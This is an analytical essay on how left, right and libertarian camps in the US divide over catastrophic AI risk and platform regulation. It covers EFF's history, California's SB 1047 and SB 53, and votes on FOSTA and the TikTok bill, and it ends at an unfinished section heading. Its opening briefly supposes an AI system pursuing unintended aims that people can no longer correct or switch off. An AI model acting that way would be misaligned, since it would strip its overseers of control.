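# The politics of AI risk: how left, right and libertarian positions on AI and social-media regulation divide and combine

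## What the dispute is about and who takes part

After more than a decade of argument over how to regulate social media, governments now face a similar argument over artificial intelligence (AI). Neither argument divides along familiar party lines. Some people on the left, on the right and in the libertarian movement warn that AI could end in catastrophe, while others in each group think the warning is overblown. Platform regulation, meaning the laws on social-media companies' liability, moderation, design and the age of their users, also has supporters and opponents in all three groups. Most of the evidence about these divisions comes from the United States, as do the political categories, some of which fit other countries poorly.

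Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. People could cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI, for instance if a terrorist group designed a pathogen with the help of a capable model. An AI system could also cause one by pursuing aims its makers never intended, if they could no longer correct it or switch it off. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It entered organised philanthropy largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. By 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, although the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was at first very sceptical.

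AI-risk advocates are people and groups who think this danger is serious enough to need action now. AI-risk critics think the danger is exaggerated or a distraction from other issues. Neither label implies a particular view of what the law should do.

### Two questions and four positions

The dispute involves two separate questions: whether AI poses a serious catastrophic risk, and whether government should impose binding rules on the companies that build it. People are often divided into "doomers", who want regulation, and "accelerationists", who don't, but many fit neither group. Some think the danger is serious but oppose regulation, because they doubt that officials can write rules that reduce it or fear that the power officials gain would become a worse danger. Others think the catastrophic risk is exaggerated but want AI regulated because of its other harms. Together with the doomers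 and accelerationists, these groups make four positions.

Public First is a political network with money from the AI company Anthropic. According to *The AI factions* (2026), Gage's field guide to American AI politics, the network believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that frontier companies therefore need binding rules now, and that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue.

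The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, disagrees on both counts. He has dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, and he thinks regulation would mostly protect the companies that ask for it. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized, it’s worse than that* (2023) quoted his warning of a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" sheltered from start-ups and open-source rivals. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another investor, who became a White House adviser on AI, calling the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do) "a distraction and harmful". Leading the Future, the political network that Andreessen helps to fund, does want a federal AI law, mainly one that would override state laws.

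The computer scientist Timnit Gebru shares Andreessen's doubts about catastrophe but disagrees with almost all of his conclusions. In March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, she and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied that talk of an AI apocalypse drew attention away from harms that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers. They still asked for regulation that would make companies disclose what data they train on and answer for what their products do. Gebru belongs to a wider camp usually called "AI ethics". Obsolete notes that its members favour regulation but tend to think people overstate the speed of AI progress, and have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or a scam.

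The remaining group fears AI but fears the state more. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes close to this position. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated his concern that superintelligent AI could bring either doom or "irreversible human disempowerment". He wants to speed up technology selectively, favouring inventions that help people defend themselves over those that help them attack, and to keep control of them decentralised and democratic. On this view, a government with sole command of the most powerful AI is one of the outcomes to avoid. But he has also discussed making companies legally liable for harm and, as a last resort, a way to temporarily slow the world's large-scale computing. The investor Peter Thiel is blunter about the state. In the interview in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he responds to the argument that AI is too dangerous to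 leave without global control of computing power by saying that such control "sounds even worse".

| | Government should impose binding rules | Government should mostly hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk is serious** | Public First | Vitalik Buterin (with exceptions) |
| **Catastrophic risk is exaggerated** | Timnit Gebru | Marc Andreessen |

The bottom row of the grid shows why a critic of AI risk is not necessarily an opponent of regulation. Gebru and Andreessen are both critics, but they would disagree about a bill that forced AI companies to disclose their training data. Gebru might well side on that bill with people who expect a catastrophe, even though she thinks them badly mistaken. Readers therefore cannot infer opposition to AI law from a list of scientists who doubt the catastrophe, or public fear of a catastrophe from a poll showing support for AI law. Social media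 had already produced a similar split. Fortune observed that Andreessen and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a severe critic of the AI industry, both connected AI with older disputes over content moderation (a platform's removal, labelling or demotion of posts) but drew very different lessons from them.

The grid simplifies people's views. Seriousness is a matter of degree, and "binding rules" covers anything from a duty to publish test results to a ban on building larger models, so two people in the left-hand column may oppose each other's bills. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to sorting researchers into an "ethics" side and an "alignment" side (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). They regard the two as overlapping communities and the standard portrait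 of each as a caricature. Their objection also applies to the grid if its cells are read as separate camps. The same person can worry about biased hiring software today and loss of control over AI in ten years, and want laws against both.

Members of the same party can also occupy different cells. The White House maintains that AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, while a group led by Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, wants the government to test and approve dangerous frontier models before their release. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* contrasts these two positions and finds that Democrats are split too. The governors of Michigan and Pennsylvania seek AI investment, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandra Ocasio-Cortez want a halt to new data centres (the warehouses of computers on which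 AI runs) and partial public ownership of AI companies. Sanders also warns about the dangers of AI itself, which is unusual on the left, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*.

### The American vocabulary

Four political labels recur throughout these debates. Conservatives, most of them Republicans, defend tradition and religion and have generally preferred markets to government. Progressives, mostly inside the Democratic Party, want to restrain companies for the sake of workers, civil rights, consumers or the environment. Libertarians want less government in both private life and business. ("Liberal" in the United States means the moderate left, which can confuse European readers.) Populists divide society into ordinary people and a self-serving elite. This is more a view of society than a policy programme, and it combines as easily with left-wing politics as with right-wing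 politics.

The labels overlap, and several apply within the Republican coalition. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places "technofuturist-libertarians" such as Andreessen, Thiel and Elon Musk on one side of the coalition and nationalist populists such as Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the other. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's slogan and the name of his movement.) The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counts three camps on the right. The most traditional, the "Skeptics", are often religious or populist, and worry about American workers and about an economy that serves Big Tech.

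Libertarians also fall into two groups. Free-market libertarians, at institutes such as Cato and R Street, oppose most economic regulation on principle. Digital civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) defend speech and privacy online, often against the government, but many of their supporters are on the left and do not object to regulating business. Progressives and libertarians have most often agreed on surveillance. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House of Representatives, was looking for libertarian allies on the right to close legal loopholes around the sale of Americans' data.

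The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge freedom of speech. It applies to the federal government, the states and public bodies, but not to private companies. A platform can therefore delete a user's post without violating the user's First Amendment rights, but a law that orders the platform to delete the post or keep it up may violate the platform's rights. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content, and usually uphold them only if the government shows that they serve a compelling purpose and are narrowly drawn. The amendment also protects hate speech and many false statements that are unprotected in much of Europe, so American legislators cannot simply copy a European platform law.

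Section 230 is an ordinary statute, so Congress can amend or repeal it. Congress passed it in 1996, partly so that websites could moderate content without taking on a publisher's liability. Under the statute, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has excluded some claims about sex trafficking. It also does not cover material that the company itself creates or helps to create, so lawyers dispute whether it covers a chatbot's answers.

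Each of the fifty states can pass its own AI or social-media laws, but a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, or it can bar states from legislating and set no rules of its own. Critics of the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, accused its sponsors of the second approach. When a politician calls for "one national framework", that could mean either approach, depending on what the framework would contain.

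A super PAC (political action committee) may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and spend as much as it likes on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but a non-profit organisation can donate to it without naming its own, so the original source of the money may stay hidden. Super PACs devoted to AI spent about $72 million in the 2026 elections, by Gage's count, and their names reveal little about them. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

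### Six factions

Gage wrote her guide for the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations to use new technology. It is a map by a participant, though one with a professional interest in knowing her opponents. The edition of 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, has six factions:

- The Tech Right, with money from venture capitalists and from OpenAI's president, expects abundance from AI, thinks regulation entrenches big incumbents and helps China, and wants a single federal law to preempt the states.
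- AI Safety believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier companies, with support from both parties.
- AI Ethics concentrates on bias and discrimination, and has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- AI Populists, on the left, object to who controls AI more than to the technology, and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.
- MAGA Populists distrust Big Tech from the right, and in 2026 made themselves felt mainly as voters who turned against data centres.
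- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Three of the six factions fit the grid easily: AI Safety beside Public First, AI Ethics beside Gebru, and the Tech Right beside Andreessen. The AI Populists do not, because the likelihood of catastrophe does not motivate them. In *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, Gage wrote that the other factions start from what AI is, while the AI Populists start from who has power. She also called them "the accountability wing of the progressive movement", which puts them closest to her institute's own clients, so she may be sympathetic to them. Buterin's corner of the grid has no faction, and neither do libertarians, although free-market institutes and civil-liberties groups have shaped internet law for thirty years. The number of factions also depends on who classifies them, and Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars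 Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) identifies only three.

Members of different factions often use the same words for different things. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) likens "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everybody supports but defines differently. According to Gage, "safety" means preventing human extinction to the AI Safety camp, addressing bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, and protecting children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right sees it as an attempt by established companies to capture their regulators. Andreessen Horowitz uses "democratize AI" to mean freely available models and light regulation, while AI Populists use it to mean public ownership and access. "Accountability" can mean technical tests of a model before release, or antitrust suits and subpoenas.

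## Digital civil-liberties groups from the 1990s to AI

The civil-liberties groups that Gage's map leaves out have argued about government and technology since 1990. They formed to stop the state from censoring and searching a new medium, and they still read AI bills with that in mind. An earlier public-interest lobby in American communications policy wanted more regulation, and part of the digital civil-liberties movement has since shifted back towards that view.

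In *Disaggregating Digital Rights*, Laura Moy, a Georgetown University law professor and former lawyer for two of the groups she describes, divides this history into three periods. Her account depends on a distinction between civil liberties and civil rights, which Americans often mention together. Civil liberties are freedoms from interference, above all by government, such as freedom of speech, religion and association, and protection from searches without a warrant. Civil rights are rights to equal treatment, which private companies can violate as easily as officials can. If a landlord turns away Black tenants, they need a law against discrimination and somebody to enforce it. Civil-rights campaigners therefore often ask the state to do more, while civil-liberties campaigners usually ask it to do less.

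### The broadcast era

In the first period, from the 1950s to the 1980s, civil rights were the main concern. The television station WLBT served Jackson, Mississippi, and about 45 percent of the people in its main service area were Black. In 1955 it cut off an NBC programme while Thurgood Marshall, then chief lawyer of the civil-rights organisation NAACP, was speaking about race relations, and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Two years later it broadcast a discussion of school desegregation with only white segregationists as speakers, and refused the NAACP airtime to reply.

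Everett Parker, a minister who ran the communications office of the United Church of Christ, led a challenge to the station's licence. He relied on the Communications Act of 1934, which obliges broadcasters to serve the public interest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sided with the station, but a federal appeals court overruled it and in 1969 threw out the licence. The case established that listeners had a legal stake in broadcasting policy. Other groups quickly used it to bring their own licence challenges, filing two in 1969 and 68 against 108 stations in 1972.

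Moy links this politics to broadcast technology. Only a limited number of stations can broadcast in one place without interfering with each other, so the government had to decide who got a frequency. In choosing stations, it could also ask whom they served. The movement lost momentum in the 1980s, when the Ford Foundation and other funders withdrew, businesses lobbied harder and the Reagan administration's FCC deregulated.

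### The founding of EFF, CDT and EPIC

The second period began in March 1990, when the US Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Austin, Texas. Agents were looking for a document about the 911 emergency system, copied from a telephone company's computer. They took the firm's computers and the files of a forthcoming book. They found no copy of the document and never charged the company, but by the time they returned the equipment, Jackson had laid off nearly half his staff. He also found that somebody had opened and deleted his customers' private email. According to EFF's own history, Jackson looked for a civil-liberties group to help him and found none that understood the technology.

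That July the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the programmer John Gilmore and the Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow set up EFF and backed Jackson's lawsuit. The court held that email deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call.

EFF nearly destroyed itself over its next big issue, a wiretapping bill. It had moved to Washington in 1992 to influence legislation, although many of its supporters wanted it to stick to lawsuits. Jerry Berman, who came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), ran the office. In 1994 Congress took up the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which would make telephone companies build their digital networks so that police could still tap them. The ACLU and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association of technologists, opposed the bill. EFF thought some version would pass and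 bargained for a milder one.

The law did pass, and many of EFF's supporters regarded the bargain as a betrayal. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that EFF ended up more than $200,000 in debt, lost half its staff and retreated to San Francisco. "We went to D.C. to play policymakers, and we got played," Kapor said. (The article treats the wiretap bill and the Clipper chip as one proposal. The chip was a separate plan, for encryption to which the government would hold a key.)

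When EFF's board gave up policymaking, Berman stayed in Washington and founded the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in 1994, taking some of EFF's staff and several of its corporate funders with him. CDT has worked with companies and officials ever since, looking for compromises. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) grew out of the technologists' association the same year and concentrated on privacy. So the groups shared a view of what the internet should be but disagreed from the start about how far to cooperate with government and business.

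### Censorship, code and Barlow's Declaration

The Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, reunited them. The groups objected to the indecency provisions, not to Section 230, which was part of the same act. Website owners could not tell which visitors were minors, so they could comply only by checking everyone's age or by removing material that adults had a right to read. Supporters of the law thought this objection was self-serving. Cathleen Cleaver of the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, said that internet users were mostly male and upper-class and did not want to change their habits to protect children.

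In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions and left Section 230 standing. The Court reasoned in part that the shortage of frequencies that had justified regulating broadcasters did not exist online. The public-interest duty that Parker had used against WLBT rested on that shortage, so the ruling gave the internet stronger protection from government but also meant that civil-rights campaigners could not use that duty online. The argument about age checks has come back several times since, most recently over chatbots. EFF opposes the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require age checks for chatbot users.

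Barlow responded to the Decency Act with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, dated 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed it. "You are not welcome among us," he told the governments of the world. "You have no sovereignty where we gather." The text became the best-known statement of the period's optimism, and Barlow later said he had predicted utopia to give liberty a head start. In practice, EFF relied on government authority, because its lawyers were asking American judges to apply the American constitution.

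One of those lawsuits, brought by Daniel Bernstein, now matters for AI. Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it on the internet. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and told him that he would need an arms dealer's licence, which it would refuse because his program was too secure. He sued with EFF's help. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that computer source code is speech under the First Amendment, and three years later an appeals panel agreed with the result.

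"Code is speech" has been a slogan ever since. The case is too weak a precedent to settle what government may do about AI models, although people sometimes use the slogan as if it did. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before they did. The case never reached the Supreme Court, although the Stanford article says it did. In 2001 a different appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

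An AI model raises the same difficulty, since its files can be published like a book but also run like a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine two strict proposals, to license AI models and to classify AI research. They conclude that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but does not rule out regulation. Scher has an interest in that conclusion because he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the development of advanced AI halted. The DVD case also supports that conclusion, at least for rules about what a model can do.

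### The charge of cyberlibertarianism

The political theorist Langdon Winner coined the word "cyberlibertarianism" in the 1990s to describe a mixture of enthusiasm for digital life and right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and the economy. He had *Wired* magazine particularly in mind. In *The Californian Ideology* (1996), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a similar mixture of hippie counterculture and free-market faith. They pointed out that public money had paid for much of the technology that adherents of this ideology credited to entrepreneurs.

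David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024 after his death, makes the charge against digital-rights groups themselves. Golumbia argues that people who consider themselves progressive end up serving corporations because they treat regulation by an elected government as the main threat to freedom online. This is the most serious version of the criticism because it concerns the effect of the groups' work and doesn't depend on whether they are sincere.

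Moy offers some support for it. She is concerned with whose views were heard once the newer groups took over. Between 1996 and 2012, witnesses from CDT appeared at eight congressional hearings with "internet" in the title. The Media Access Project, one of the organisations formed after the WLBT case, sent a witness to one such hearing. The project closed in 2012 because it could not raise enough money.

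EFF's early dealings with business also fit the charge. In 1996 it helped launch eTRUST, a seal of approval for websites' privacy practices. Companies preferred the seal to a privacy law. Shari Steele, a staff lawyer who later ran EFF, called it "untenable" to defend people's privacy while supporting an industry body meant to prevent privacy rules. EFF spun the project off in 1998.

The groups' defenders can point out that EFF, CDT and EPIC have all since supported privacy laws that bind companies. EFF also backed the FCC's 2015 net-neutrality rules, which made internet providers treat all traffic alike, while free-market libertarians at Cato opposed them. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a company that used automated facial analysis on job applicants. EFF says of its own work, "We challenge corporate overreach just as we challenge government abuses of power."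 Any advocacy group might say that about itself, so EFF's support for net neutrality is better evidence that it differs from libertarians like those at Cato.

### The return of civil rights

Moy dates her third period from 2013. Around that time, the Black Lives Matter movement began, and Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected, much of it from companies. Researchers were showing that software could discriminate even if nobody intended it to. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads hinting at an arrest record than searches for names common among white Americans.

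In February 2014 fourteen organisations, including the ACLU, published the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data, which called for fairness in automated decisions and an end to high-tech profiling. CDT, EPIC and EFF did not sign, and at that point all three still thought of privacy mainly as an individual's control over personal data. By early 2019 the principles had 43 endorsements, including those of CDT and EPIC but not EFF.

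As a result of the change, nearly fifty groups, from civil-liberties organisations to the NAACP, urged the House of Representatives in 2022 to pass a privacy bill that would have limited the data that companies could collect and banned discriminatory uses of it. The bill got through committee but never reached a vote of the full House.

The two traditions remain divided over hate speech. In 2018 CDT and EFF endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, under which platforms should publish figures on their moderation, notify users whose posts are removed and allow appeals. Civil-rights groups such as Color Of Change wrote a different set of recommendations, Change the Terms, under which platforms should ban hateful activity. A company could follow both, but Moy found no organisation that had endorsed both, and very few that discussed the disagreement in public. The same split appears in the votes on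 social-media bills.

"Cyberlibertarian" therefore describes the 1990s better than the present, and EFF better than EPIC. The history also suggests two reasons for being wary of a law against catastrophic AI risk. People from the civil-liberties tradition may worry about the power such a law gives officials over software, while people from the civil-rights tradition may accept state power but want it used first against algorithms that already deny people jobs and loans.

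### From malicious use to SB 1047

EFF joined the discussion of dangerous AI early. In February 2018 it was one of the organisations behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, along with OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security and two university institutes that studied threats to humanity's survival, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 26 authors included Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. The paper described attacks that AI could make cheaper or more effective over about the next five years, such as automated hacking, weaponised drones and personalised propaganda.

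All of these are cases of people misusing AI, and EFF already worked on computer security. The report is not evidence that EFF ever feared a system escaping human control. But it did suggest exploring whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing, and sometimes share their work only with selected recipients. EFF had defended Bernstein, so it was notable that it put its name to this idea, even as a question for further study.

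SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and similar disasters. It would also have created CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster. EFF (2024) took a "support if amended" position in a letter of 26 March to the chair of the state Senate's judiciary committee. EFF liked CalCompute as a counterweight to private companies and asked for the bill to "focus on" it. Such an amendment would have removed most of what AI-risk advocates wanted.

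EFF's first complaint was that the bill's definitions were unclear. A safety incident included a model engaging on its own in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". The bill also listed specific dangerous capabilities and added other threats of comparable severity, and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable and by what measure. In its letter, EFF predicted that if few people understood how to comply, only the richest companies would be able to operate. Andreessen has a similar fear, but EFF proposed a public competitor as the remedy.

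EFF thought it "should be standard" for developers to assess the risks of their systems. But it objected to criminal penalties for a developer whose assurance of safety turned out to be wrong, because they would punish people for failing to predict the future. The bill allowed 30 days to correct an error made in good faith, and EFF doubted that problems would appear so quickly. Wiener responded to this kind of criticism by saying that the crime was perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. Legislators replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties that August.

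EFF also doubted that anyone could make a model safe in itself, because users decide what to do with it. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a model that could not write phishing emails could not write ordinary ones either. The example works well for fraud but less well for the weapons the bill was mainly about, because detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal are dangerous in themselves.

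The privacy objection drew most directly on EFF's past. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters collect identifying information about certain customers, keep records for seven years and hand them to the state on request. Operators would also have needed a way to shut a model down. EFF thought the bill did not make clear when the attorney general or another agency could demand the records or the shutdown, and feared "troublesome government control over models" that people were using lawfully. CALEA had also required companies to build in a capability for officials to use later.

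Finally, the letter argued that focusing on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". Gebru and her co-authors had made the same argument a year earlier.

AI-risk advocates dispute this partly by denying that the danger is remote. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from California academics. That report said the evidence that models contribute to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March 2025 draft. Several companies had also said that year that their models posed increased biological risks. A sceptic can answer that companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, but this objection does not apply to the academics, who had no such product to sell.

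The other ground is that people can worry about one kind of harm without worrying less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential threats from AI became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments do not settle the matter, because legislators' time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern. Still, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, which suggests that the legislature was not too distracted to deal with present harms.

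### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the 2025 law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It has no customer-records duty, shutdown requirement or criminal penalties, but it keeps the CalCompute plan. One of the late amendments listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois now also have frontier-model laws based on transparency and incident reporting.

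So SB 53, the law California passed, leaves out most of what alarmed EFF in 2024, though it still addresses catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the other side of the debate, thinks the law falls far short of what the public needs.

The US government soon moved closer to the kind of control over models that EFF had feared. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which would have barred government contractors from doing business with it, but a court temporarily blocked the sanction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it switched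 the models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) in Foreign Policy In Focus.

EFF supported Anthropic in court, arguing that the Pentagon's sanctions were unconstitutional retaliation. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, EFF lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026) also set out the group's objection to the export controls. Other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme, under which developers could offer them for government testing 30 days before release. Noble and McSherry did not reject regulation, and criticised the administration for weakening rules against serious threats such as AI-enabled attacks on government systems. They said AI policy should respond to real risks and be "no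 more burdensome than necessary to protect the public".

They were too dismissive of Mythos's technical capabilities. They called finding and exploiting software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model and suggested that Mythos was at most a modest improvement. "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The complaint about retaliation doesn't depend on this, because the government isn't allowed to punish a company for its views even if its product is dangerous.

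In this episode, officials used existing export controls, and blocking SB 1047 had done nothing to prevent that. Opponents of frontier-model laws can cite the episode as evidence of what officials do once they can switch a model off. Supporters could reasonably conclude that a vendetta would have been harder to pursue under a statute that specified when the government may intervene and let a court review the decision.

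EFF's priorities have otherwise changed little since the SB 1047 letter. In September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI and creating a "kill switch". Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed it in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* as the start of a needed discussion. They added that the most immediate concerns were harms already happening, such as biased employment decisions, rather than "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence". In a statement that June, EFF's Guariglia (2026) had questioned whether the intelligence agencies and the military, which were adopting AI quickly, were meeting their duties on transparency and civil liberties.

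EFF does not support every rule against present harms, either. It has fought AB 412, a California bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. *California's A.B. 412* (Mullin, 2025) warned that the requirement could crush start-ups and cement a monopoly for the largest companies, and *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026) repeated that compliance was practically impossible. EFF has long favored sharing in copyright disputes, which on this bill puts it on the same side as the AI companies and at odds with Gebru, who wants training data disclosed.

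The other three organisations cite much the same present harms but ask for different things. CDT has been the most willing to work on the details of rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 its European office criticised a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models because it required companies to assess catastrophic risks but made assessing risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, largely optional. CDT wanted to widen the code's duties, whereas EFF had wanted to remove those in SB 1047.

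The ACLU and EPIC have focused on how automated systems affect people now and on keeping states free to legislate on those effects. All four groups have opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws, unlike the tech right and most free-market libertarians. An important reason for the ACLU was that a federal block could eliminate state protections against discriminatory algorithms.

The four disagree most clearly over how far the First Amendment limits the regulation of companies. EPIC would allow the most regulation. When the social-media company X challenged a California law that required platforms to report on their moderation policies, EPIC filed a brief supporting the state. It also defended California's law on the design of online services for children, which EFF, CDT and the ACLU opposed in court. Frontier-model laws such as SB 53 likewise require companies to publish statements about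 their own products. If a developer challenged one as compelled speech, EPIC would probably defend the state. EFF would have a harder choice, since it said in its 2024 letter that developers ought to assess their risks but has spent three decades resisting government control of what people publish.

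## Opposition to social-media regulation on the left and the right

EFF and the ACLU have had more success against platform regulation in court than in Congress. Social-media bills that reach the floor usually pass by wide margins. The few members who vote no come from both parties and often object for different reasons.

| Bill and chamber | For | Against | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA, House, February 2018 | 388 | 25 | 14 Republicans, 11 Democrats |
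| FOSTA, Senate, March 2018 | 97 | 2 | Ron Wyden (Democrat), Rand Paul (Republican) |
| TikTok bill, House, March 2024 | 352 | 65 | 50 Democrats, 15 Republicans |
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate, July 2024 | 91 | 3 | Wyden, Paul, Mike Lee (Republican) |

The Senate numbers are weak evidence because they are small, Wyden and Paul account for most of them, and party leaders rarely schedule votes they expect to lose. The House votes and the positions of outside groups are better evidence that the opposition is mixed.

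### FOSTA and TikTok

FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, exempted some sex-trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018. Its main target was Backpage, a classified-advertising site that traffickers used to sell children. Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, argued against the bill in a debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018). He expected traffickers to move to parts of the internet that search engines don't reach. He also thought some companies would stop looking for illegal posts, because a company that looked could be sued over the ones it missed. Facebook supported the bill, and Wyden argued that it did so because, unlike a start-up, it could afford the legal costs.

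Wyden proposed giving federal investigators and prosecutors $20 million a year for five years instead. The Senate rejected that by 78 votes to 21, and Paul, the only other senator who opposed FOSTA, voted against the proposal. Wyden withdrew another amendment, under which platforms could not be held liable solely for moderating posts or failing to moderate them. A lawyer had objected that it would protect Backpage, which screened its advertisements and edited ones it knew were selling children. The lawyer represented the family of a murdered 16-year-old whom a trafficker had advertised on the site.

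Later events mostly support Wyden on criminal enforcement. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing law a few days before President Trump signed FOSTA. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the offence the law created only once. But the sponsors also wanted victims to be able to sue, and a federal appeals court has since let one such suit proceed against a software company that had worked for Backpage.

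ProPublica's *House Vote 91* lists 14 Republicans and 11 Democrats who voted against FOSTA in the House. They included Pramila Jayapal, a leading progressive from Seattle, and Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican close to Trump. Three of the Democrats, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, represented parts of Silicon Valley, so local business may also have influenced their votes.

The TikTok bill required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it within about six months or lose access to American app stores. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, objected that America's adversaries shut down media platforms and that the United States should not do the same. Representative Ocasio-Cortez thought Congress had rushed. Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky, called the bill a Trojan horse because he expected presidents to use it against other websites.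 The minority who opposed the bill came from both parties, but more than three-quarters were Democrats.

A revised version became law that April, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. Trump put off enforcing it until American-led investors took control of the app. Techdirt, a technology-policy blog that had opposed the ban, pointed out in July 2026 that ByteDance still owned 19.9 percent and that users had never needed to switch to a new app.

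### The case against the Kids Online Safety Act

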